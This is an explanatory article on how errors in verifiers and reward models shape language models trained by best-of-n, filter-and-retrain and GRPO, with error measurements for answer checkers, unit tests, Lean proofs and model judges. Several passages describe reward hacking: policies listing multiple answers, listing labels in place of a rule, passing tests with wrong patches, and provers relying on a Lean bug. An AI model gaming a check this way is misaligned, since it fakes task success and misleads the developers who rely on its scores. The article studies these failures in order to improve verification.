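# How the quality of verifiers and reward models affects the language models they steer

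## How does a verifier or reward model steer a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text, called the prompt. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, after which it can finish a sentence but is not yet very good at answering questions. A second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant or a problem solver. In much of this phase, the model writes several responses, something else scores them, and the developer uses the scores to make high-scoring responses more common. After training, a system can also use scores by generating several responses to a user's question and returning the highest-scoring one.

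The scores come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict which response people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the technique as one for problems that are hard to specify. In mathematics and programming, a program can score responses more directly by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from Tülu 3, a published post-training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) recounts.

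Both kinds of scorer can make mistakes. An answer key may list only one of several correct ways to write an answer, and a test suite covers only some inputs. A preference model learns from a limited number of comparisons. Steering makes whatever the scorer rewards more common, so the scorer's mistakes can become regular patterns in the model's output.

### The terms

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *verifier* is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects a response, which is equivalent to scoring it 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi sort automatic verifiers by what they do with the response. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by testing a program with unit tests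 or checking a formal proof with the proof checker Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, also separate outcome verifiers, which judge only the final answer, from process verifiers, which judge the reasoning step by step.

A *reward model* gives each response a number on a scale instead of a yes or no. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses so that it scores the preferred one higher.

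The *true reward* is the score the designer wants the model to maximise, as given by a judge that makes no errors. In practice nobody has access to it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an unknown function that the preference data reflect. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical ground-truth verifier that is often too expensive or technically infeasible to use in training, so a cheaper one is used instead. Gupta and Joshi point out that someone must also decide what the true reward is. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, a correct answer that follows from flawed steps should count as wrong.

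### Eight answers to one question

For example, the prompt might be "What is 5/8 − 1/8?", with the reference answer 1/2. The policy writes eight responses, and a crude verifier accepts any that contain the characters "1/2".

| No. | Response | True reward | Verifier's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
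| 5 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | 4/0 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 1/4 or 1/2 | 0 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |

(The last column is for reinforcement learning, discussed below.) Three responses are correct and the verifier accepts three, but not the same three. It rejects the correct answer "0.5" and accepts "1/4 or 1/2", which is wrong because it gives two answers instead of one.

**Best-of-n** sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Here n is 8 and three responses tie for the highest score. If the system breaks the tie at random, the user receives a correct answer two times in three, compared with three in eight for a single unchecked draw. A reward model would seldom produce ties, because its scores are graded. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy with either scorer, so the next eight draws come from the same distribution and the scorer must run again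 each time.

**Filter-and-retrain** changes the policy. Lambert, who uses the older name rejection sampling, lists the steps: generate several responses per prompt with the current model, score them, select the best, and fine-tune the model on the selection with the same next-word-prediction loss used in ordinary instruction training. In the example, the developer keeps responses 1, 2 and 7, and the model trains on response 7 in the same way as on the two correct ones. The developer discards response 3 along with the actual mistakes. Training doesn't act directly on the discarded responses, which lose probability only because the kept responses gain it.

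With a graded score, the developer also has to choose whether to keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In Lambert's worked example of five prompts with four responses each, selecting across all prompts keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another, so the model gets no training on the latter.

**Reinforcement learning** makes use of the rejected responses too. The version that recurs in research on verifiers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline against which it judges each response. GRPO does without that network and uses the average score of the group. Each response gets an *advantage*, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

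*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*₈)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*₈)

The mean reward in the table is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. An accepted response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and a rejected one (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. When the score covers the whole response, *DeepSeekMath* gives the same advantage to each of its tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as sampling, scoring, normalising and updating. The updated policy then generates the next samples.

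So the update pushes "1/4 or 1/2" up as much as the two correct answers. It also pushes "0.5" down as much as "4/0", which filter-and-retrain would not do. *DeepSeekMath* describes both kinds of training with one scheme, in which a multiplier scales each response's contribution to the update. In filter-and-retrain, the multiplier is in effect one for a kept response and zero for a discarded one. In GRPO, ignoring the mechanisms that limit the size of each step, the multiplier is the advantage, which can be negative.

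The advantage is relative, so if the verifier accepts every response in a group or rejects every one, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. If the verifier had accepted only one of the eight responses, that response would have had an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. A lone accepted response thus gets a much stronger push than one among several, whether or not the verifier was right to accept it. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the group standard deviation depends on a convention, so the exact figures do too. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it changes the table's +1.29 and −0.77 to +1.21 and −0.72.

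### The penalty for drifting

A policy that chases a score can lose abilities it had before. Many recipes therefore charge it for moving away from the model it started as. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, one draws responses from the current policy, compares the probability the policy now gives each of them with the probability the starting model gave, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. If the two models are identical the result is zero. In the form that Razin and colleagues use, with the divergence written out, training seeks to maximise

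E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · E[log π(*y* | *x*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*)]

where *x* is the prompt, *y* a response drawn from the current policy π, π₀ the starting model, and E the average over such draws. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the starting model wrote one time in eight and the policy now writes half the time has a log ratio of log 4, about 1.39. One that the starting model almost never wrote has a far larger ratio, so the policy can make it common only if the reward is worth the cost.

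Lambert derives the policy that strikes this balance exactly. Each response's new probability is its starting probability times exp(*r*/*β*), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model could write only the eight responses in the table, each with probability 1/8. With *β* = 1, the share of responses that the verifier accepts rises from 37.5% to 62%, and the share that is correct rises to 49%. With *β* = 0.25, the shares rise to 97% and 65%. The correct share can never pass two thirds, however small *β* becomes, because response 7, which is incorrect, gets the same reward and penalty as responses 1 and 2.

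Some recipes omit the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, which does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Others apply it in different places. The standard PPO recipe subtracts it from the reward at each token, while *DeepSeekMath* puts it in the training loss, so the advantages are still computed as above.

### Counting a verifier's errors

A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects. For example, a strict verifier and a lenient one might judge the same 200 responses, 100 of which are correct.

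| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 80 | 100 |
| Correct, rejected (false negative) | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong, accepted (false positive) | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong, rejected | 100 | 80 |

The false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses accepted, is 0% for the strict verifier and 20% for the lenient one. The false-negative rate, the share of correct responses rejected, is 20% for the strict verifier and 0% for the lenient one. *Youden's J* combines the two rates by subtracting the share of wrong responses accepted from the share of correct responses accepted. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a verifier that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J. Both verifiers have a J of 0.8 (0.8 − 0 for the strict one and 1 − 0.2 for the lenient one). Both are also 90% accurate, with 180 right verdicts out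 of 200.

The usual measure for reward models is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the right order. It can also be calculated from the table, where matching every correct response with every wrong one gives 10,000 pairs. The strict verifier ranks 8,000 pairs correctly and ties on the other 2,000, where it rejects both responses. The lenient verifier also ranks 8,000 correctly and ties on 2,000, where it accepts both. Razin and colleagues' definition counts a tie on such a pair as a miss, so each verifier has a pairwise accuracy of 80%. Counting a tie as half right would give 90%, which equals (1 + J)/2 for any yes-or-no verifier. Pairwise accuracy does not measure how far apart two scores are. It is also separate from reward variance, which is the spread of scores over the responses a policy is likely to write.

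These summary figures do not distinguish the strict verifier from the lenient one, but a developer would quickly notice the difference. Of the 120 responses the lenient verifier accepts, 20 are wrong, so one in six examples in a filter-and-retrain set would be wrong. The strict verifier accepts no wrong responses but rejects a fifth of the correct ones. If those are all of one kind, such as decimals, the policy gets no examples of that kind.

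Another weakness of plain accuracy is that it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. If only 10 of the 200 responses were correct, a verifier that rejected everything would be 95% accurate, but its J would be 0.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same error rate can differ in which responses they get wrong. Egashira and colleagues call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, not on the prompt or any other feature of the response. For example, a grading server might drop one request in twenty and record a rejection each time. The way an answer is written doesn't affect the chance of this happening, and the rate stays the same throughout training.

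A *systematic* error depends on some property of the prompt or the response. One example is the rejection of "0.5". V and colleagues give a similar one, a rule that does not treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as equal. The rate of such errors can change during training even if the verifier stays the same. As the update makes decimals less likely and fractions more likely, the policy writes fewer decimals and the verifier wrongly rejects fewer answers. The policy loses little in this case because it can write the same correct answer as a fraction.

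Accepting "1/4 or 1/2" is also a systematic error, but a worse one, because it rewards a response that should fail. A policy that learns to answer "1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 3/4" will be rewarded on many fraction problems without doing any subtraction. An *exploitable* error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as much as on the verifier. For example, a verifier might accept any response containing some obscure symbol, but a policy that never wrote the symbol would never be rewarded for it.

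*Reward hacking* means obtaining a high reward through a loophole in the scoring without doing the intended task. Egashira and colleagues treat training failures caused by systematic errors, especially false positives, as a special case of it. Reward hacking can happen without any cunning by the model. When a list of fractions scores above the group average, the update makes such lists more probable, so the next group of samples contains more of them. If the lists replace real calculation, the measured reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

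## What mistakes do verifiers make, and how often?

To count a verifier's mistakes, researchers need a more reliable way to tell which responses are correct. Some have people or stronger models rejudge the responses, and others build test cases whose correct verdict they already know. Nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of responses, so they describe a verifier before training has changed what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests and model judges more often err by accepting wrong ones.

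### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its notation and compares it with the reference answer. An error at any of these steps can make it reject a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of rule-based checkers by Huang and colleagues (2026). On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers.

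Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked for the causes of errors in four checkers without needing anyone to grade a response. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers and ran the checkers on the results. Some rewrites could not change an answer's value, such as adding a full stop after a fraction, so rejecting one was a false negative. Others changed the value, for example by adding one to a number, so accepting one was a false positive. The 43 kinds of rewrite produced 307,420 verdicts.

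| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Same, without synthetic answers | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | 87.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
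| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows show the same software library under two settings, which disagree on 49.9% of the rewrites. Many of the failures are trivial. For example, both settings accept one half written as a fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for mathematics, but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop.

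The string normaliser's top score excludes sets and unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle. The normaliser rejected all 2,696 rewrites of those kinds, and counting them would lower its score to 87%, level with the cascade. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite when it reached a verdict, but it crashed or timed out on the other 12.7%. A training run that gives no reward after a crash would treat those correct answers as wrong.

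The audit's one striking false positive also came from the cascade, which accepts any number within one part in ten thousand of the reference. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Of 1,287 off-by-one answers, it accepted the 16% where the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest.

These percentages are more useful for locating faults in the software than for predicting how many correct responses a policy would lose, because Xin did not weight the rewrites by how often models write them. For example, the full-stop fault doesn't affect a policy that never puts a full stop after its answer. But developers do encounter similar faults in practice. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one checker that dropped an exponent while reading an answer and another that occasionally stalled.

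In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for correct answers that a checker had wrongly rejected in real model output. They had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters write four responses to each problem in a large mathematics collection, then kept the 226,000 responses that gave an answer in the required format but failed a widely used checker, Prime Verifier. Two other language models marked these again and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake, so the count is probably not too high. It could be too low, since it leaves out correct answers that either model missed.

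The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false-negative rate. Suppose a policy answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a checker rejects 90 of those correct answers and all 100 wrong ones. Its false-negative rate is 10%, but 90 of its 190 rejections, or 47%, are mistakes. The share of rejections that are mistaken rises as the policy improves, even if the checker stays the same.

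Ordinary language in answers was the most common cause of verifier mistakes. In one case, the reference answer was "any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Differences in notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality, also caused mistakes.

To recover correct answers that Prime Verifier wrongly rejects, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, to re-read only the responses that Prime Verifier rejects. This added about 6% to the compute used in training. With TinyV, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues had built from questions with hard-to-check answers, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. The average gains on the other three benchmarks were 0.2 and 1.6 points, but those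 were graded with Prime Verifier, which would miss any improvement in answers it cannot recognise. TinyV can also accept wrong answers that Prime Verifier had correctly rejected, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported.

A verifier that compares answers perfectly can still be wrong if the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang (2026) tried to build a set of deliberately wrong labels from a model's mistakes. But 16.4% of the supposed mistakes were correct answers that had been marked wrong because the reference answer was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

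### Unit tests

Unit tests cover only some inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs will pass. The best-known early demonstration used HumanEval, a set of programming problems for comparing models. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9% when Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded its tests 80-fold. Liu and colleagues also found errors in 11% of the reference solutions.

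Adding tests does not reliably show which programs are correct, because the added tests can be wrong too. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, Zhang (2026) found that the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that, on inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong. The extended tests had rejected the rest by mistake, so treating the extended tests as ground truth would have roughly doubled the original tests' apparent false positives.

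Larger software tasks leave more room for a wrong program to pass. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to write a patch for a real bug in existing software, and the patch is checked with the project's tests. Rajan (2026) searched for incorrect patches that passed. Gupta and Joshi report that the search succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. On R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks, it succeeded on at least 25%. These figures are the share of tasks where a determined search can find a wrong patch that passes. The share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much smaller, but reinforcement learning is also a kind of search, and it rewards any patch that passes, even if it's wrong.

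Rajan also had language models write tests to close the loopholes. Of these tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch, so the fix replaced false positives with false negatives.

### Formal proofs

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows how a valid formal proof can certify the wrong claim. The policy writes the proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step is valid and that the proof establishes a given formal statement. A person or a model first had to translate that statement from ordinary mathematics, and the kernel does not check the translation.

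One of their examples concerns the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period, but the definition it used trivially counted a smaller number as one, so no sequence could meet the assumption. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean's kernel accepted a very short proof that established nothing about sequences. Lean's arithmetic can also make a formula that looks right mean something else, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and defines 2/0 as 0.

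Such errors can go unnoticed until a prover exploits them. Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of Problem 124 in the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. That version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof.

A mistranslation can also make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 statements with mechanically proven defects, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In training, no attempt at an impossible statement is rewarded, while with a weakened statement the policy is rewarded for proving something easier than the developer wanted.

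The training program also has to receive the kernel's result correctly. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let one command report success even though no proof had passed the usual check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced 4,833 warnings across five benchmarks and their variants, of which 398 came with a machine-checked proof of a defect. These counts don't give an error rate, because many variants contain the same problems and a warning may be a false alarm. *Ground False* reports that of 367 statements in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, 28% were false and another 27% were not false but failed to match the original problem. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, which suggests that careful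 translation matters a great deal.

Careful human review can still miss mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people translated by hand and then reviewed. Language models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. The team confirmed these mistakes and fixed them before release.

Automatic translation adds to the risk of error when Lean is used to judge ordinary written answers. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements with valid proofs. About 74% were true and non-trivial, but only about 43% captured the original problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. The 43% is a rough estimate because it rests on one person's reading of 45 examples.

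*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* found a similar loss when it tested translation and proof together on olympiad problems. Published accuracies for the two steps were 97% and 69%, which would give about 67% if the steps failed independently. The best combined system reached about 36%, and much of the shortfall came from formal statements that did not match the problems.

### Model judges

A model judge can reject more correct answers than a rule-based checker, and accept more wrong ones, even though a language model can recognise that "0.5" equals 1/2 without a specific rule. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while the model judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

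A judge's average error rate can hide where it fails. Without a reference answer, one judge rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Some judges also accept responses with no content, and a policy that learns to produce such responses can collapse in training.

Following the majority vote of several judges reduces errors only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges are each wrong on 20% of responses. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 2% of responses, but if all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 20%.

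Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real judges share. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli then calculated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel:

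*n*eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On three other sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel, but identifying that judge requires reference answers. Agreement among the judges was also a weaker sign of correctness than it would have been if they were independent. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with roughly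 0.02% for independent judges.

Using judges from different companies helped little. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning first lowered it to 1.94.

Ambiguity cannot be the main explanation for the shared "errors", though some may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The result also held when the judges compared pairs of responses, as a preference model does. Kohli did not use the panel's verdicts to train a policy.

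Shared errors are also a problem for measurement. Gupta and Joshi report that Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a panel of frontier models and found false-positive rates of 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones. If the weak judge and the panel accept the same wrong response, this method misses the error.

### Why some verifiers reject and others accept

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong responses or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. An answer checker compares the response with one written form of the answer, so its errors are mostly rejections of correct answers written another way. Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour and a wrong program can pass.

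A rule-based program will also accept wrong answers if it checks only a by-product of the task. In one set of logic puzzles, the policy was supposed to find a general rule that explains how some examples are labelled, but the checker tested only whether the labels were right. Some trained policies listed the labels instead of finding a rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In the code tasks, the type of error depended on who wrote the tests. The existing tests accepted wrong patches, and the tests that models wrote to replace them rejected the correct one.

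Some learned scorers are more likely to reject a correct response than to accept a wrong one. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones in measurements by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) that Gupta and Joshi cite. Both rates depend on the cutoff used to turn the reward model's score into a verdict, since a higher cutoff produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. The wrong responses in this test were made by deliberately corrupting text. If such corruptions are easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, the reward model would accept more than 2.0% of wrong responses in real use.

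## Do random mistakes change where training ends?

The chance of a random error depends only on whether a response is correct, so the policy cannot learn to trigger or avoid these errors. In theory, random errors slow reinforcement learning but do not reverse it, as long as the verifier accepts correct responses at a higher rate than wrong ones. In some experiments, they also lowered final accuracy. Systematic errors, which a policy can sometimes exploit, can do much more harm.

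### Why the sign of J matters

Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO one prompt at a time. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers the prompt wrongly, FP the verifier's false-positive rate and FN its false-negative rate. Youden's J is then 1 − FN − FP. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, so the average reward is

*q* = (1 − FN)(1 − *p*) + FP · *p* = (1 − FN) − J*p*

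Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation σ is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). A correct response earns 1 − FN on average, so GRPO's normalisation gives it an average advantage of (1 − FN − *q*)/σ, or J*p*/σ. A wrong response earns FP on average, and its average advantage works out at −J(1 − *p*)/σ. The gap between the two is

J*p*/σ + J(1 − *p*)/σ = J/σ

The standard deviation is never negative, so J alone decides which kind of response the update favours. To find how fast *p* changes, Rad and colleagues treat the update as continuous and obtain

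d*p*/d*t* = −η · (J/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is above 0, *p* falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is 0, the update has no preferred direction, although the luck of small groups still moves the policy about. If J is below 0, *p* rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew. Rad and colleagues call the switch at J = 0 a phase transition. All this assumes that the policy sometimes gets the prompt right, since otherwise training has no correct answers to reinforce.

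Without a KL penalty, every verifier with a positive J leads to the same end point in this analysis, and noise affects only how long training takes. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. That estimate is too low for the last stretch of training if the verifier rejects some correct answers. When nearly every response is correct, most rejections are mistakes, and they keep σ from shrinking as it would with a perfect verifier. The share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*², so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many steps instead of just over three times as many.

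### Two verifiers with the same J

J sets the direction, but the strength of the signal also depends on σ, which varies with the kinds of errors the verifier makes and the difficulty of the prompt. Suppose a stricter verifier has 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, and a more lenient one has 30% false positives and 10% false negatives. Both have a J of 0.6. The table gives the gap J/σ for each.

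| Policy's answers that are wrong | Perfect verifier | Stricter verifier | More lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 1.64 |

When 90% of answers are wrong, the stricter verifier accepts 16% of all responses, of which 7 points are correct and 9 are wrong. The standard deviation is √(0.16 × 0.84), or 0.367, so the 0.6 difference in acceptance rate between correct and wrong answers is a gap of 1.64 standard deviations. The more lenient verifier accepts 36%, with 9 points correct and 27 wrong, so its standard deviation is 0.48 and its gap is 1.25. Of the answers each verifier accepts, 44% are correct for the stricter one and 25% for the lenient one. When only 10% of answers are wrong, the lenient verifier has the larger gap, because most errors now come from rejecting correct answers.

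On hard prompts, a developer choosing between verifiers of equal J should prefer the one with fewer false positives, even if it rejects more correct answers. This advantage disappears when the policy is right half the time, and above that rate the more lenient verifier gives the stronger signal. A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so neither verifier will be better on all of them.

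The table assumes very large groups. With groups of eight, some contain only acceptances or only rejections, and the policy learns nothing from them. The gaps in the first row then shrink to about 2.3 for the perfect verifier, 1.3 for the stricter one and 1.1 for the lenient one, but their order stays the same. Learning can be slow even when the gap is large. With a perfect verifier, a prompt that the policy gets wrong 90% of the time improves about a fifth as fast as one it gets wrong half the time, because the factor *p*²(1 − *p*)² is much smaller.

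### What happened in experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They ran each program against its tests and randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs per setting, after 1,410 training steps without a KL penalty.

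| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction at the predicted point. At a J of −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability, though longer responses may explain part of the fall. A deteriorating policy may write longer responses, and the training software gave no reward to those over the length limit, which would have lowered J further. The experiment can't show whether the noisier runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

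At a J of 0.3, the verifier that made only false negatives trained a better policy than the one that made only false positives. Rad and colleagues link this to different rates of progress late in training, but progress at that stage is faster with the verifier that makes only false positives, which trained the worse policy. The difference early in training is a better explanation, because progress is then faster with only false negatives. For a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

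A policy can tolerate a lot of random noise in mathematics too. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, so J was only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. When they flipped the rewards on half of the questions, which makes J zero, the policy didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise and collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

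In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, without a KL penalty. Each time a prompt came up, they chose at random whether to invert every test result for its group of responses. They measured the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, less a penalty for responses with no code block. Late in training, the score was 0.890 with clean rewards, 0.884 with 20% of groups inverted, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The small losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.8.

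Inverting a whole group is fairly mild noise. It exactly reverses every advantage in the group, so inverting groups with probability *f* multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2*f*, which keeps the correct sign for any *f* below one half. Flipping single responses can scramble the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 with whole-group inversions, 0.864 with flips of single responses and 0.854 with flips of single test results, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The figures for the two finer-grained flips come from two runs each.

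Even with half of the groups inverted, the best score in each run averaged 0.599, above the untrained model's 0.487. The test results carried no information in this setting, but Plesner and colleagues still penalized missing code blocks, so the policy could learn to format its answer properly. Late in training, the average score had fallen to 0.355, below the untrained model's, though the runs differed widely.

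### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to prioritize precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) over recall (the share of correct responses that are accepted). But Plesner and colleagues draw no such general conclusion in the current version of their paper, and they explain why their test could not support one.

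The test covered 25 combinations of error rates, with one run for nearly every combination. Each group had one random draw for turning all its passes into failures and another for turning all its failures into passes. If both happened, the advantages reversed. If only one happened, every response got the same reward and the policy learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two error rates leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged, so the design cannot show which kind of error is worse, but the swapped pairs give an idea of how much single runs vary. The best score was 0.860 with 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, and 0.886 with the rates swapped.

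Plesner and colleagues' objection applies to errors that affect a whole group at once. When errors affect each response independently, as in Rad and colleagues' analysis, swapping the false positive and false negative rates does matter, but which verifier is better depends on how often the policy is right. The direct evidence that false positives do more harm at equal J is Rad and colleagues' pair of results at 0.3, which came from a policy that was wrong most of the time.

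### When random errors lower the end point

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion than Rad and colleagues. In its experiments, random flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points depending on the model, as Gupta and Joshi report. Differences in the training set-up explain at least some of the disagreement.

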